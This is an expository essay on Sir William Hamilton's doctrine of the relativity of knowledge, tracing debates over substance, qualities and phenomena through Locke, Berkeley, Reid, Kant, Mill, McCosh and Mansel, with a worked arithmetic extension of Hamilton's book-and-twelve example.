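# Whether We Can Know More of a Thing than Its Effects: The Argument from the Relativity of Knowledge

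## The question and its terms: substance, quality and appearance

The relativity of knowledge is the doctrine that we know things only as they relate to our own faculties, not as they are in themselves. Sir William Hamilton (1788–1856), professor of logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh, gave it the form that British and American philosophers debated in the mid-nineteenth century. He applied it to both mind and matter. On his view, we know a stone by its hardness, weight and colour, and a mind by its thoughts, feelings and desires, but we know nothing about whatever has the hardness or does the thinking except that it exists. Few philosophers now use Hamilton's vocabulary, but there is still debate over a closely related thesis called humility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humility Regarding Intrinsic Properties*, its defenders hold that we know what material things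 do and how they are arranged, but never the underlying properties they have independently of other things.

John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), illustrated the problem with an orange. We call the orange yellow because it gives us a particular sensation of colour, soft because a slight effort of the muscles overcomes its resistance, and sweet because it causes a certain pleasant taste. We call it a globe, somewhat flattened at the ends, because of further sensations, though psychologists in Mill's day disagreed about whether sight supplied any of these at first or only touch and the muscles did. When we cut it open, the rind, pulp and juice differ in colour, taste, smell and consistency, and these too are differences in what we feel. Mill concluded that what we term the properties of an object are "the powers it exerts of producing ...".

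The orange also affects other things. It tips a balance, its juice reddens litmus paper, and oil squeezed from the rind flares in a candle flame. We learn of these effects through our senses, as we do the others, when we see the pan drop or the paper change colour.

If we take away all of an orange's qualities, whether anything is left depends on whether we mean the sensations it produces or its powers to produce them. An orange in a shut drawer produces no sensations, but we still call it yellow, meaning that it would look yellow if someone opened the drawer in daylight. Mill called this kind of property a power, and philosophers now also call it a disposition. It consists in how a thing would behave, or affect other things, in given conditions. We can easily subtract the sensations, since they come and go while the orange stays, but the powers are harder to subtract. The puzzle is whether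 the orange is something beyond all that it does or would do, something that has those powers and accounts for them.

Some philosophers reply that nothing is left, and that the word "orange" stands for a group of sensations that regularly occur together. Others think we know perfectly well what is left, namely a body of a certain size and shape, with its parts arranged in a certain way. Hamilton held that something is left but that we cannot know what it is.

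### Two questions about hidden things

Hamilton's claim is not a general distrust of reasoning from the seen to the unseen, though it is easily mistaken for one. A physician who meets the same fever in every house that draws on one well will suspect something in the water, and may be right long before anyone examines it under a microscope. Astronomers inferred the planet Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus, then found it with a telescope in 1846. Such cases raise what we may call the *question of inference*, which is whether we can conclude from observed effects that some unobserved thing produces them. In many cases we plainly can, and the difficulties are practical, chiefly ruling out rival causes.

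Suppose the physician's colleagues find the germ. They learn its length and shape under the microscope, the dyes it takes up, the temperature at which it grows and the poison it releases. All these findings concern how the germ affects light, dye or living tissue, and ultimately an observer. We can now ask about the germ what we asked about the orange: does any list of effects, however long, tell us the nature of the thing that produces them? Finding the germ has not answered this *question of nature*.

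On Hamilton's side of the dispute, having more senses would not let us know the things behind phenomena. Mill, setting out the view of those who believe in such unknowable things, imagined a being with two or three more senses than we have. It would meet phenomena we have no conception of and understand many familiar ones better, much as a sighted person knows more than someone born blind. But on that view, it would have gained only "an increased number of relations between them and us".

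A person can therefore answer yes to the question of inference and no to the question of nature without contradiction. The encyclopedia entry *Hamilton, William (1788–1856)* reports that he gave both answers about the absolute, meaning what exists free of all relation and condition. He held that we can know that it is, but not what it is. Inferring a hidden substance differs from inferring a germ, because a germ is a body with a size and a position, and somebody may eventually see it. No observation could reveal the substance of an orange as something further alongside its colour and weight. The success of bacteriology is therefore no direct evidence that substances exist, and we can be ignorant of substances without having any reason to doubt what bacteriologists find.

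### The terms

A *substance*, or substratum, is the thing we suppose has and underlies the qualities we observe. Hamilton traced two senses of the word to two Latin verbs. In the first sense, a substance is what exists by itself rather than in something else, and in the second, it is what stands under qualities and supports them. He thought both senses refer to the same thing, considered apart from its qualities in the first sense and together with them in the second.

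A *quality* is any feature we ascribe to a thing, such as the orange's colour or a person's capacity to reason. A quality is essential if the thing could not lose it and still exist, as with a body's length, breadth and thickness. Other qualities are accidental, such as the whiteness of a wall.

A *mode* is a particular way in which a thing exists or appears. Hamilton's example was a piece of wax, which may be round or square, solid or fluid, and can change from one state to another while remaining wax. It must always be in some mode, but it need not be in any particular one. Whether something counts as a substance or a mode can also depend on what we are relating it to. Hamilton observed that a sheet of paper is a substance in relation to its whiteness but a mode in relation to matter.

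A *phenomenon* is a thing as it appears to, or affects, a knower. Hamilton preferred this Greek word to the English "appearance" because "appearance" can also mean what merely seems to be so. The yellow of an orange is a phenomenon, but it is not an illusion. He spoke of modes and qualities when considering a substance as existing, and of phenomena when considering it as known, so the orange's yellow can be called either a quality or a phenomenon. A *thing in itself* is a thing considered apart from its relation to any knower, and *absolute knowledge* would be knowledge of a thing in itself. "Absolute" here means the opposite of "relative", not "certain", so someone could be certain that an orange is yellow without having any absolute knowledge of it.

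John Locke (1632–1704) gave the distinction between *primary* and *secondary* qualities its classic statement in a chapter of about ten pages in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Robert Wilson, in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, calls that chapter the most influential and heavily discussed treatment of the subject in the history of philosophy. But he also notes that John Mackie, in 1976, reported a wide belief among philosophers that whatever Locke had said on the matter was wrong.

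Locke counted solidity, extension, figure, number, and motion or rest as primary qualities. If a grain of wheat is divided, each part still has all of these, and so must parts too small to perceive. He counted colours, sounds, tastes and smells as secondary qualities, which in the bodies themselves are only powers to produce sensations in us by the size, shape and motion of their minute parts. He distinguished the two by resemblance. Our idea of a round thing resembles the roundness in the thing, whereas our sensation of sweetness resembles nothing in the sugar. He pointed out that a fire that warms us at one distance hurts us at a shorter one, and since nobody takes the pain to be in the fire, he asked what reason anyone has to put the warmth there.

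On Locke's account, then, the properties Mill lists for the orange are of two kinds. Its sweetness and yellow colour consist in what it does to us, but its shape is part of what the orange is like whether or not anybody looks. If Locke is right, we can already answer at least part of the question of nature. Mill himself treated shape and taste alike, as powers of causing sensations. He noted that some philosophers went further and reduced even the fact that the orange's parts lie outside one another to a difference in our sensations, and that others protested vehemently.

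### What Hamilton's readers took for granted

Locke's primary qualities still have to belong to something, but he said much less about what that is. In the *Essay*'s chapter on substances, reprinted in *The Works of John Locke*, he observed that certain simple ideas constantly go together, so we presume that they belong to one thing and give them one name. Because we cannot imagine how they could subsist by themselves, "we accustom ourselves to suppose some substratum" in which they subsist and from which they result. Locke's substratum thus both holds the qualities together and produces them, though he denied that we have any clear idea of what it is. He added that our idea of the substance of spirit is as clear as our idea of the substance of body.

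George Berkeley (1685–1753), the Irish philosopher and bishop, asked what it could mean for matter to "support" extension, since it does not do so as pillars support a building. Without the metaphor, he argued, we are left with only the idea of being in general and a relation that nobody can explain. He therefore denied that material substance exists, and held that bodies are collections of ideas in minds. According to lecture notes from the University of Western Ontario, he rejected bodies in the sense of unthinking substances that exist independently of any mind, but insisted that ordinary people do not mean this when they talk of bodies. He still accepted minds as substances, in which the ideas exist.

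David Hume (1711–1776) extended the treatment to the mind. He reported that when he looked inward, he always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, and never a self that had it. Mill grouped the followers of Berkeley and Hume together as holding the most extreme form of the relativity of knowledge. In their view, sensations come in fixed groups and in a fixed order, but we have no evidence of a hidden cause behind them, so there is nothing further for us to be ignorant of.

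Thomas Reid (1710–1796), the leading figure of the Scottish school of common sense, thought philosophers had gone wrong by assuming that the mind apprehends the world only through its own ideas or impressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scottish Philosophy in the 19th Century* calls this assumption the "way of ideas", which Reid traced to Descartes, Malebranche and Locke. He held instead that we perceive real things themselves, a view known as direct realism. An object affects the sense organ, a sensation follows, and the mind passes to a perception of the object by natural instinct, without reasoning. By common sense Reid meant the basic principles at work in human belief, not whatever most people happen to think. Thomas Brown, who held the chair of moral philosophy at Edinburgh from 1810, doubted that Reid and Hume disagreed very much. He said that Reid bawled out that we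 must believe in an outward world and whispered that we can give no reason for it, while Hume cried out that we can give no reason and whispered that we cannot get rid of the belief.

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) agreed with neither side, holding that things in themselves are real but that we can know only phenomena. In Mill's outline of the doctrine, the mind also contributes a good deal to those phenomena. We see the orange in a place because our perceptive faculty must represent whatever we see as in some place, but the thing in itself need not be in any place. Kant treated time in the same way. He held that unity and plurality, cause and effect, and even the relation of a substance to its qualities belong to our way of conceiving things, not to the things themselves. Locke's contrast between sweetness and shape remains, since sweetness comes from our senses and shape depends on space, a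 form that the mind imposes, but shape no longer gives us knowledge of the orange itself.

### Hamilton and his works

Unlike most of his British contemporaries, Hamilton knew both of these traditions at first hand. He studied at Glasgow, where Reid had taught, and then at Oxford. He visited Germany in 1817 and 1820 and learned German. According to the University of Sioux Falls' *Sir William Hamilton (1788-1856)*, this made him the first significant British philosopher to encounter the movement Kant had begun. From 1821 he held a chair of civil history at Edinburgh.

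Hamilton's reputation began with three essays in the *Edinburgh Review*. "The Philosophy of the Unconditioned" (1829) was nominally a review of lectures by the French philosopher Victor Cousin. Kant's successors Fichte and Schelling had tried to escape what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "scandal" of things in themselves that nobody can know. Hamilton replied that the search for a philosophy of the unconditioned was futile. "The Philosophy of Perception" (1830) defended Reid against Brown, and "Logic" followed in 1833. The essays helped him win the chair of logic and metaphysics in 1836. A stroke in 1844 left him partly paralysed. His annotated edition of Reid appeared in 1846, with dissertations that, as Mill noted, break off mid-sentence. He reprinted the *Edinburgh Review* essays with additions in 1852.

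Hamilton's fullest statement of his philosophy appeared only after his death, when two of his followers, Henry Mansel and John Veitch, published his lectures on metaphysics in 1859 and on logic in 1860. Mill thought the lectures added less than one might have expected, but he recognised them as the only consecutive exposition of Hamilton's philosophy. In 1865 Mill attacked that philosophy from an empiricist position, objecting among other things that "relative" has several meanings, some of which make the claim that knowledge is relative a truism. James Hutchison Stirling attacked it the same year from the position of German idealism. Hamilton's standing fell quickly, and the University of Sioux Falls biography suggests that later readers accepted Mill's verdict too readily.

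William Hamilton was open to criticism from both sides because he tried to combine views from Reid and Kant. He agreed with Reid that we perceive external things immediately, and with Kant that we know only phenomena. In his lectures he gave three reasons for the second claim: we know existence only in special modes, we know only those modes that correspond to our faculties, and our faculties modify whatever they take in.

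## Hamilton's argument, step by step

Hamilton had defined psychology as the science of the phenomena of the mind, and in the eighth lecture of *Lectures on Metaphysics and Logic* he explained what a phenomenon is. He thought the best way to do this was to state and explain a "great axiom", that all human knowledge is only of the relative or phenomenal. He wrote the course in 1836 and 1837 for students who were mostly in their second year, and he never revised it for publication, so the argument is short and relies heavily on illustrations.

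At the end of the discussion he set out his three reasons in order:

1. We do not know existence absolutely and in itself, but only in special modes.
2. We can know these modes only if they stand in a certain relation to our faculties.
3. The mind knows even the modes that do stand in that relation only under modifications, which the faculties themselves determine.

Each reason starts from what the previous one leaves us to know. The claim about modes limits our knowledge of an orange to such things as its being visible or having a taste. The claim about faculties excludes any of these modes for which we have no sense or power of thought. According to the claim about modification, whatever remains reaches us altered. But one claim can be true when another is false. A being might have a faculty for every mode and still know only modes, and another might have just two senses, neither of which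 altered anything. James McCosh, in the *Dublin University Magazine* (1859), found "an immense number and variety of assertions" in Hamilton's summary, and accepted some and rejected others.

### What "matter" and "mind" stand for

Hamilton began with the claim about modes and asked what we know of matter. He said that the word "matter" names either something known or something unknown. As a name for something known, it means what appears to us under the forms of extension, solidity, divisibility, figure, motion, roughness, smoothness, colour, heat, cold and so on. In this sense, it is a single name for a set of phenomena that we find together.

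He then gave two reasons why we think of something beyond these phenomena. They appear only together, so our nature compels us to think that something joins them. And we cannot think of phenomena as phenomena of nothing, so we have to regard them as the qualities of something that is extended, solid and figured. This something is the substance, the other meaning of "matter". Considered apart from its phenomena, Hamilton said, it is to us "as zero". We can neither know nor conceive it except in its qualities and effects, and only a law of thought gives it what he called "a kind of incomprehensible reality".

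Locke says that we "accustom ourselves" to suppose a substratum, which suggests a habit we might have done without, whereas Hamilton thought that nobody could think otherwise. If the supposition is only a habit, the fact that qualities regularly occur together might be enough to explain it. If it is a law of thought, we need to decide whether a thought we cannot avoid is therefore true.

Hamilton treated "mind" in the same way. The word names something known when it refers to the states of knowing, willing, feeling and desiring of which a person is conscious, and something unknown when it refers to whatever has those states. He held that we can define mind, even our own, only from its manifestations.

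In the next lecture he listed three mistakes that philosophers had made about substance. Some denied that the phenomena have any unknown ground, which reduced mind and matter to two series of associated qualities. He replied that they contradicted our primary beliefs, and that they admitted the phenomena are connected but allowed no cause for the connection. Others speculated about what the unknown ground is like apart from its phenomena, which he thought philosophy could not discover. The rest treated one of the phenomena as the substance of the others. Descartes, at least as Malebranche and other followers understood him, took thought to be the substance of mind, and some English writers took solidity and extension to be the substance of body. Hamilton thought all his objections to the first view applied to this one, presumably because thought and extension are themselves phenomena and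 need a ground too.

Hamilton's complaint about the missing cause makes substance look like a hypothesis. We notice that certain qualities always occur together and infer something that accounts for it, much as a physician infers from a pattern of illness that something is in the well. But the physician's hypothesis can fail, because a germ in the water would produce some patterns of illness and not others. Hamilton's substance is compatible with any set of qualities, since by his own account we can conceive nothing about it that would lead us to expect one set over another. It meets his demand for a cause but doesn't explain why yellow goes with sweetness in an orange and with sourness in a lemon.

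#### Why there are two substances

Hamilton held that mind and matter are two series of phenomena, because we find them so. Most of his readers took it for granted that they are also two different things, but on his account the existence of two substances is "only inferred from the seeming incompatibility" of the two series as phenomena of one substance. We know of nothing that thinks because it has length and breadth, and we cannot see how one thing could have both a shape and a desire, so we assign the shapes to one unknown thing and the desires to another.

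The inference is weak by Hamilton's own standards, as he concedes with the word "seeming". To show that one substance could not have both series of phenomena, we would need to know what that substance is and what it excludes, and he denied that anyone knows this. We only find it difficult to conceive of one substance having both. A single unknown thing might still have both series, or each of the many things we call bodies and minds might have its own unknown substance. The claim about modes does not require two substances, only that whatever has the qualities is something other than the qualities.

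### The sides of the universe that face us

To support the claim about faculties, Hamilton asked his students to picture the universe as a polygon with a thousand sides, or a hundred thousand, each representing one mode of existence. All the sides may be equally essential, but perhaps only three or four face us, meaning that we have organs suited to them. The eye corresponds to the side of visible existence, the ear to the side of audible existence, and so on.

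Hamilton then imagined that every eye and ear had been destroyed. What they could have seen and heard would still exist. If people left with only touch, smell and taste declared that no other modes of existence were possible, they would make the same mistake as we would if we denied any mode beyond the reach of our five senses. He concluded that we have no right to assert that anything exists beyond what we know, or to deny that something may.

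His second picture is a block of marble with four inscriptions, in Greek, Latin, Persian and Hebrew. Each of four travellers can read only his own language. The Greek reads about the siege of Troy, the Roman about the expulsion of the kings, the Persian an oracle of Zoroaster, and the Jew a commemoration of the Exodus. Any one of them would be rash to conclude that the marble has no other meaning. Hamilton's editors traced the example to the Dutch philosopher François Hemsterhuis.

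He also read the class a long passage from Voltaire's story *Micromégas*, in which a giant from another star talks with an inhabitant of Saturn. The Saturnian has seventy-two senses and counts three hundred essential properties of matter, among them extension, impenetrability, mobility and gravity. The giant thinks this is a small number, though suited to such a small planet.

These examples make a good case that our knowledge is incomplete, but a weaker one that we know only appearances. The Greek traveller reads the Greek correctly, and his inability to read Hebrew gives him no reason to doubt what he learns about Troy or to think that the inscription he can read is partly his own work. McCosh readily accepted that we know things only so far as we have the capacity to know them, and remarked that in this sense even divine knowledge is relative. He thought "partial" or "finite" a better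 word than "relative" for knowledge that leaves some things out.

### Ten thousand senses

Hamilton saw that someone might take the polygon and the marble as his whole case, and he closed this part of the lecture by removing the limit they illustrate. Suppose that material existence could exhibit ten thousand phenomena, and that we had ten thousand senses to apprehend them. We would then miss nothing that any sense could reveal. Yet he said we would still be as ignorant of existence absolutely and in itself as we are now.

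The supposition separates the claim about modes from the claim about faculties. Mill imagined a being with only two or three extra senses. Under this supposition we have no mode left to discover, yet we are still no nearer to the thing that has them, because each sense adds one more quality and the substance is not a quality. In the picture of the marble, a traveller who had learned all four languages could read everything on the block, but he would still have read only inscriptions. The picture is imperfect here because he could also tap the stone and weigh it, whereas Hamilton would count its hardness and weight as further inscriptions.

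Even if each of the ten thousand senses also conveyed its mode unaltered, which is more than Hamilton supposed, we would still not know the substance. The claim about modes depends on how Hamilton divided things up. Whatever we come to know about a thing counts as one of its modes, and the substance is what remains when we set all the modes aside. So no discovery about human eyes, ears or brains could confirm or refute the claim.

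Hamilton drew a related distinction in a pencil note on a blank leaf of the lecture. He wrote that "absolute" can mean the opposite of "partial" or the opposite of "relative", and he thought he should have said that our knowledge is both partial and relative. With the ten thousand senses, our knowledge would no longer be partial, but it would still be relative, because we would know the thing only in relation to our senses.

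Hamilton supported the claim about modes with authorities rather than a proof. He said that philosophers had been "singularly harmonious" in admitting it, and that Reid did not deserve the praise he had received for noticing it. Melanchthon, the sixteenth-century reformer, had written that we see substances only when they are clothed in their accidents, and that we somehow reason from these accidents to the differences between substances. The Renaissance scholar Julius Caesar Scaliger thought that we perceive outward accidents but do not know the inner forms, like the fox in the fable of the fox and the stork, which licks the outside of a glass vessel and cannot reach the food.

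The authorities Hamilton cited support him less than they seem to, because they were not all talking about the same thing. He cited Aristotle's remark that we cannot know matter in itself. But Aristotle used "matter" to mean what takes on a form, as bronze takes on the form of a statue, and he did not think the form was unknowable. Scaliger held nearly the reverse, that we fail to know the forms.

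### The book and the number twelve

Hamilton thought the impurity of our knowledge mattered more than its limits. He held that we know things only as they seem to us, not as they are. In his view, every piece of knowledge is made up of several elements, and the main task of philosophy is to separate them and find out where each came from.

Hamilton gave the example of seeing a book. The light and the eye both affect what we see, so he said that the full object presented to the mind has three components: the book, which emits or reflects light; the medium through which the light passes; and the living organ of sense. If the full object equals twelve, the book may contribute four, the medium four and the organ four. Someone who forgot the medium and the organ would credit the book with all twelve. The editors traced this illustration to Hemsterhuis too, and thought Hamilton had improved it.

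The mind has no share in this sum, but Hamilton added that it too contributes, and that we are as likely to overlook its contribution as that of the senses. He thought that the hardest problems in philosophy arise in settling how much of an act of knowledge comes from the knower and how much from the thing known. Assigning too much to the knower leads to idealism, and too much to the object leads to materialism. Later in the course, in a passage that McCosh quoted, he divided the twelve again, giving six to the external reality, three to the bodily sense and three to the mind. He offered those figures only as an aid to "some rude conjecture". Neither set of numbers is a measurement, and the change from four to six does not mean that he had revised his estimate of the book.

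Hamilton did not explain how anyone could work out the shares, although his programme for philosophy requires doing so. He also did not say how the example fits his other view, that we perceive the extension and solidity of bodies immediately.

#### An extension of the example

Hamilton considered one book and one observer. We extend his example to show what someone could learn about the shares by comparing several totals. We keep his figure of 4 for the medium throughout, and suppose two books, which contribute 4 and 7, and two readers, whose organs contribute 4 and 5. The first reader gets a total of 12 from the first book and 15 from the second. The second reader gets 13 and 16.

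Suppose instead that the books contribute 2 and 5, and the organs 6 and 7. All four totals are the same as before. Each sum in the table lists the shares of the book, the medium and the organ, in that order.

| What happens | One set of shares | Another set of shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader sees first book | 4 + 4 + 4 | 2 + 4 + 6 | 12 |
| First reader sees second book | 7 + 4 + 4 | 5 + 4 + 6 | 15 |
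| Second reader sees first book | 4 + 4 + 5 | 2 + 4 + 7 | 13 |
| Second reader sees second book | 7 + 4 + 5 | 5 + 4 + 7 | 16 |

Someone who knew only the totals could not tell which set of shares was the true one. Other sets fit too, because we can take any amount away from each book's share and add the same amount to each organ's without changing any total. If no share can fall below zero, the first book may contribute anything from 0 to 8.

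In both sets, and in every other set that gives these totals, the second book contributes 3 more than the first, and the difference between the two organs is 1. The totals therefore determine these differences, but not how much either book contributes.

Adding more readers would not help. Suppose a third reader gets 17 from the first book and 20 from the second. This reader's organ contributes 9 in the first set of shares and 11 in the second, and both sets still fit everything observed. Each new reader brings one new unknown share, which we can adjust to suit whatever we have assumed about the books. To settle the level, we would need to know the size of at least one share from a source other than the totals. Examining a reader's eye would not provide this, because the examiner also sees with their own eyes and so gets only another total.

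The result holds only if the shares are added together and an organ contributes the same amount whichever book is in front of it. If the shares multiplied instead, we could work out the ratio between the books from the totals, but not the difference. If an organ added something extra for one book and not for the other, we could not work out even the difference, because part of the 3 might come from the reader. Hamilton did not say which of these is closer to real perception.

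We can use this arithmetic to judge an objection of McCosh's. He thought it dangerous to suppose that the mind adds anything in perception. If it adds one thing, he asked, why not ten things, or everything, until we end in absolute idealism or absolute scepticism? He allowed that sensations and feelings attach themselves to our knowledge, but thought that anyone of sound sense could tell them apart from it. Our example does not lead to idealism. The same organ gives 12 with one book and 15 with the other, so the reader cannot have supplied everything, and at least the second book must contribute something. But McCosh also seems too confident in sound sense, since comparing the totals, however carefully, would not separate the reader's share from the book's.

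The example also shows that the claim about modification has little to do with substance. If somebody discovered that the book's share is exactly four, that figure would measure what the book does to the light. It would be knowledge about the book with nothing added by the medium or the eye, but it would still be knowledge of a mode. Hamilton would say that we had purified our knowledge of the phenomenon and learned nothing about what underlies it.

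### The law of the conditioned

Besides these three reasons, which concern what our faculties can give us, Hamilton had a principle about what we can think, the *law of the conditioned*. He held that to think of something is to think of it under conditions, as limited by and related to something else. *William Hamilton on Causation* describes the relativity of knowledge as the positive expression of this law and our inability to think of anything unconditioned as its negative expression.

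In its exact form, the law is that everything we can conceive lies between two extremes that contradict each other. They cannot both be true (the principle of contradiction), but one of them must be (the principle of excluded middle). Yet we cannot conceive how either could be true.

Space was Hamilton's main example. Either space has bounds or it has none. We cannot think of it as bounded, as a whole with no further space beyond it, because we always imagine more space outside the boundary. To think of it as infinite, we would have to add one finite region to another without end, which would take infinite time. Instead, we think of a space that is very large but still finite.

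The same thing happens when we go from the largest to the smallest. Any piece of space, however small, has some extent, so we can think of half of it and can never conceive of a smallest piece. But we cannot carry out an infinite division in thought either. With time, we cannot conceive of a first moment with no time before it. We also cannot conceive of a past without a beginning, since an infinite series of moments would then have come to an end in the present one.

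He called the two extremes the *Absolute* and the *Infinite*. The Absolute is what is unconditionally limited, a finished whole, and the Infinite is what is unconditionally unlimited. Hamilton noted that "absolute" also has another sense, the one it has in "absolute knowledge", but said that in this context he used it strictly to mean "finished". His main target was the post-Kantian philosophers who claimed a positive notion of "the Absolute". He objected that they had conflated two mutually exclusive notions, each of which contains only our failure to think.

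#### Weakness and deceit

Hamilton took the pattern of opposed arguments from Kant's antinomies, which are pairs of apparently sound proofs with contradictory conclusions, for instance that the world has a beginning in time and that it has none. *William Hamilton on Causation* explains that he drew a different lesson from them than Kant did. He complained that Kant had made speculative reason "an organ of mere delusion", and held that our faculties are "weak, but not deceitful". He thought that we fail to understand either conclusion, rather than proving both, and that we still know by reason that one of them is true.

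Hamilton seems here to conceive that something inconceivable is the case, which may look like another kind of contradiction. *William Hamilton on Causation* answers by distinguishing direct from indirect conceiving. Nobody can directly conceive what it is like to be a bat, but we can indirectly conceive that there is something it is like to be one. In the same way, we may conceive that space is infinite or that it is bounded, without being able to conceive an infinite or a bounded space.

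Hamilton also distinguished two reasons why a thought may be unavoidable. Some thoughts are necessary because of a power of the mind. For example, we cannot help thinking that two times two is four, because we see that it is true. He called this *positive necessity*. Other thoughts are unavoidable only because our mental powers are limited, and he called this *negative necessity*. He compared the second kind to a falling stone. If a stone rose from the ground, we would be justified in supposing some special force, but gravity is enough to explain why it falls. Likewise, if a weakness of mind explains why we must think something, we should not credit ourselves with a special insight into its truth.

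McCosh denied that the two extremes are equally inconceivable. He thought that Hamilton had used "conceive" in two senses. We cannot picture space without bounds, but to conceive can also mean to think or judge, and we cannot judge that space has bounds. He argued that separating picturing from judging removes the conflict, and that the judgement that space has no bounds is a power of the mind, not a weakness. Hamilton had considered the distinction and replied that picturing and judging coincide in this case, since to think of an infinite whole we would have to put it together in thought.

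McCosh had the better argument on this point, at least about infinity. Mathematicians now define an infinite collection as one whose members can be paired one to one with the members of a part of it, as the whole numbers can with the even numbers. We can understand this definition and reason from it without adding anything up. It also resolves some of the paradoxes in Hamilton's notes. He argued that an inch and a foot each have infinitely many parts, and that one infinity cannot be larger than another, so an inch must equal a foot. But two lines can have equally many points and different lengths. This doesn't tell us whether actual space is infinite, but it does suggest that our difficulty with infinity was partly a difficulty with picturing it, and that a later generation may learn to conceive some of what an earlier one found inconceivable.

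#### Cause and substance

Hamilton thought it a merit of his law that it explained two of our most basic beliefs, that every event has a cause and that every phenomenon has a substance. He worked out the explanation for causes. We cannot conceive of anything absolutely beginning to exist, so when gunpowder appears we think it must have existed before in another form, as sulphur, charcoal and nitre. In his view, to say that a thing had a cause is just to say that it existed before in another form. But we are equally unable to conceive of something that had no beginning. The belief in universal causation therefore has only a negative necessity, and Hamilton thought it false in at least one kind of case. As *William Hamilton on Causation* points out, he believed on moral grounds that human beings have free will, and he took a free act to be an absolute beginning.

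McCosh observed that Hamilton had not formally applied the law to substance and quality. He doubted that it would fit, because the relation of a quality to its substance involves no endless series like those of space, time and causes.

Hamilton said that the belief in substance is an application of the law of the conditioned. If so, we posit something beneath the qualities of an orange because we cannot think of qualities on their own. That is a negative necessity, like the belief that every event has a cause, and it is no better evidence that there really is a substance. When Hamilton rejected the view that mind and matter are only series of qualities, however, he relied on the truthfulness of our primary beliefs, as though the belief in substance were a positive insight. In the argument from the relativity of knowledge, he needed this stronger reading to say that an unknown substance exists,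 but the law of the conditioned supports only the weaker one.

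## What "relative" can mean, and whether the conclusion follows

Hamilton gave three reasons why our knowledge is only relative, but he treated "relative" as though it had one plain meaning. Mill found several, and he spent a chapter of the *Examination* separating them before he turned to Hamilton's version. He thought the doctrine is true and has important consequences in one sense, but gets gradually weaker in others until it is a truism "hardly worth enunciating in words". So when a philosopher stresses the relativity of knowledge, readers have to question him closely to find out how much he means by it.

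The psychologist Alexander Bain used "relativity of knowledge" for the principle that we are aware of a thing only by its difference from something else. On this principle, a person who had only ever felt one temperature would have no notion of warmth. Mill set this sense aside because it concerns the relation between one object of knowledge and another, while Hamilton meant the relation between an object and the mind that knows it.

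### Four things the doctrine could mean

The most substantial version is that we know only the effects things have on us. On this view, when we call an orange round, we report how it looks and feels, or would look and feel, and we know nothing else about its shape. Mill noted that people who accept this still disagree about what produces the effects. The followers of Berkeley and Hume saw no reason to believe in anything beyond the sensations, while Kant and Herbert Spencer were sure that something exists beyond them and that we can never know it.

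They also disagreed about how much the mind adds. Kant thought the mind supplies space and time, while David Hartley, James Mill and Bain thought we build our notions of place, extension, substance and cause out of sensations that we have repeatedly had together. Thomas Brown explained our notion of extension this way, but thought many of our intellectual ideas could not be broken down further. They all agreed that we know nothing of a thing except the impressions it makes on us.

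John Stuart Mill accepted this version and applied it to every possible knower. He argued that if things have an inmost nature apart from all the impressions they could make on any being, then no being could know it, and we attach no meaning to the words when we say that God does. His reason, as he put it in the first edition, was that an intelligence could know such a nature only if it impressed that intelligence in some specific way, because "this is the only idea we have of knowing".

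At the other extreme, "relative" expresses only the truisms that we can know only what we have the power to know and that our knowledge is relative to us because we have it. Mill thought that a philosopher who believed that certain properties are in the thing itself, and that we perceive them there directly, could mean nothing more than this by "relative."

A view between the truisms and the substantial version is that we perceive things as they are, but that the mind may add something of its own, as a poor lens puts fringes of colour around whatever we look at. This view gives "relative" a real meaning. But Mill pointed out that people who hold it cannot consistently say that all our knowledge is relative, since they think that we have some absolute knowledge and sometimes mistake relative knowledge for it.

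The versions give different accounts of the orange's shape. If we know only effects, "round" describes what the orange does to our eyes and hands. If the doctrine is a truism, the orange itself is round, and we know this because we have eyes and hands. If we perceive things as if through a coloured glass, the orange has a shape of its own, but we may have got it slightly wrong. So to find out which version Hamilton held, we need to look at what he said about shape.

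### Hamilton on primary qualities

In his edition of Reid, Hamilton called his own position *natural realism* and explained it by dividing qualities into three classes, in passages that Mill quoted at length. He held that we apprehend primary qualities, such as extension and figure, "as they are in bodies". We apprehend secondary qualities, such as smell and taste, as they are in us, and only infer that something in the body causes them. Hamilton added a class of his own, the *secundo-primary* qualities, which are mechanical, like a body's resistance to pressure. He thought we apprehend these in both ways.

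Hamilton argued that if we perceive nothing that is really extended, matter "sinks into something unknown and problematical", and we can describe it only as the hidden cause of certain feelings. He even said that we could work out all the primary qualities from the bare notion of body, without consulting experience.

Yet in his lectures, Hamilton put extension, solidity and figure in the same list as colour, heat and cold, and said that we know matter only in its qualities and effects. He wrote those lectures about ten years before the edition of Reid appeared, so he may have changed his mind. John Veitch, who had helped to edit them, thought it unfair to hold such hasty work against him. Mill answered that Hamilton kept delivering the lectures for as long as he taught, which he would hardly have done if he had thought them inconsistent with his later views.

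Hamilton had foreseen part of the difficulty. In a footnote to his edition of Reid, he explained that by calling a thing "known in itself" he meant only that we know it immediately, and not through a representation such as an idea in the mind. He did not mean that we know it out of relation to us. "This is impossible," he wrote, "for our knowledge is only of the relative."

Mill accepted the explanation but thought it left the main question unanswered. Even if we perceive an orange directly, we can still ask whether we perceive an effect of the orange on us or something in the orange beyond any such effect. A person who burns a finger feels the pain directly, with no image in between, but the pain is still only an effect of the fire. We can also learn the shape of a lake indirectly, from a surveyor's map, even though the lake has that shape whether or not anybody maps it. On Mill's reading,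 Hamilton repeatedly said that the primary qualities are something in the thing itself, so he could not also hold that we know only effects.

Mill tried several ways to reconcile the two claims. One was to read "as they are in bodies" as meaning only that bodies have something in them that causes our perceptions, but Hamilton said exactly that about secondary qualities, to contrast them with primary ones. Another was to say that we know shape both in itself and through its effects on us, but Hamilton reserved that description for the secundo-primary qualities. A writer in the *Edinburgh Review* suggested that qualities are relative to the substance that has them, not to us. Mill agreed that this was part of what Hamilton meant, but quoted passages in which Hamilton also called our knowledge of qualities relative to our faculties. He concluded that Hamilton held the doctrine only in the form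 of truisms that nobody disputes.

### The acid, the alkali and the horseshoe

Mansel, Hamilton's chief follower at Oxford, replied a year later in *The Philosophy of the Conditioned* (1866). He accused Mill of assuming that whatever is wholly relative must be wholly mental. Mansel thought that the object and the mind combine in perception as an acid and an alkali combine in a neutral salt, where both are really present though each has altered the other. On this view, what we perceive is wholly relative, because no part of it is just as it would have been alone, yet it still contains matter. He also compared the object to iron, which remains iron when a smith has forged it into a horseshoe. A man may know horseshoes without having seen iron ore, but nobody would call the horseshoe a mere product of the smith's mind.

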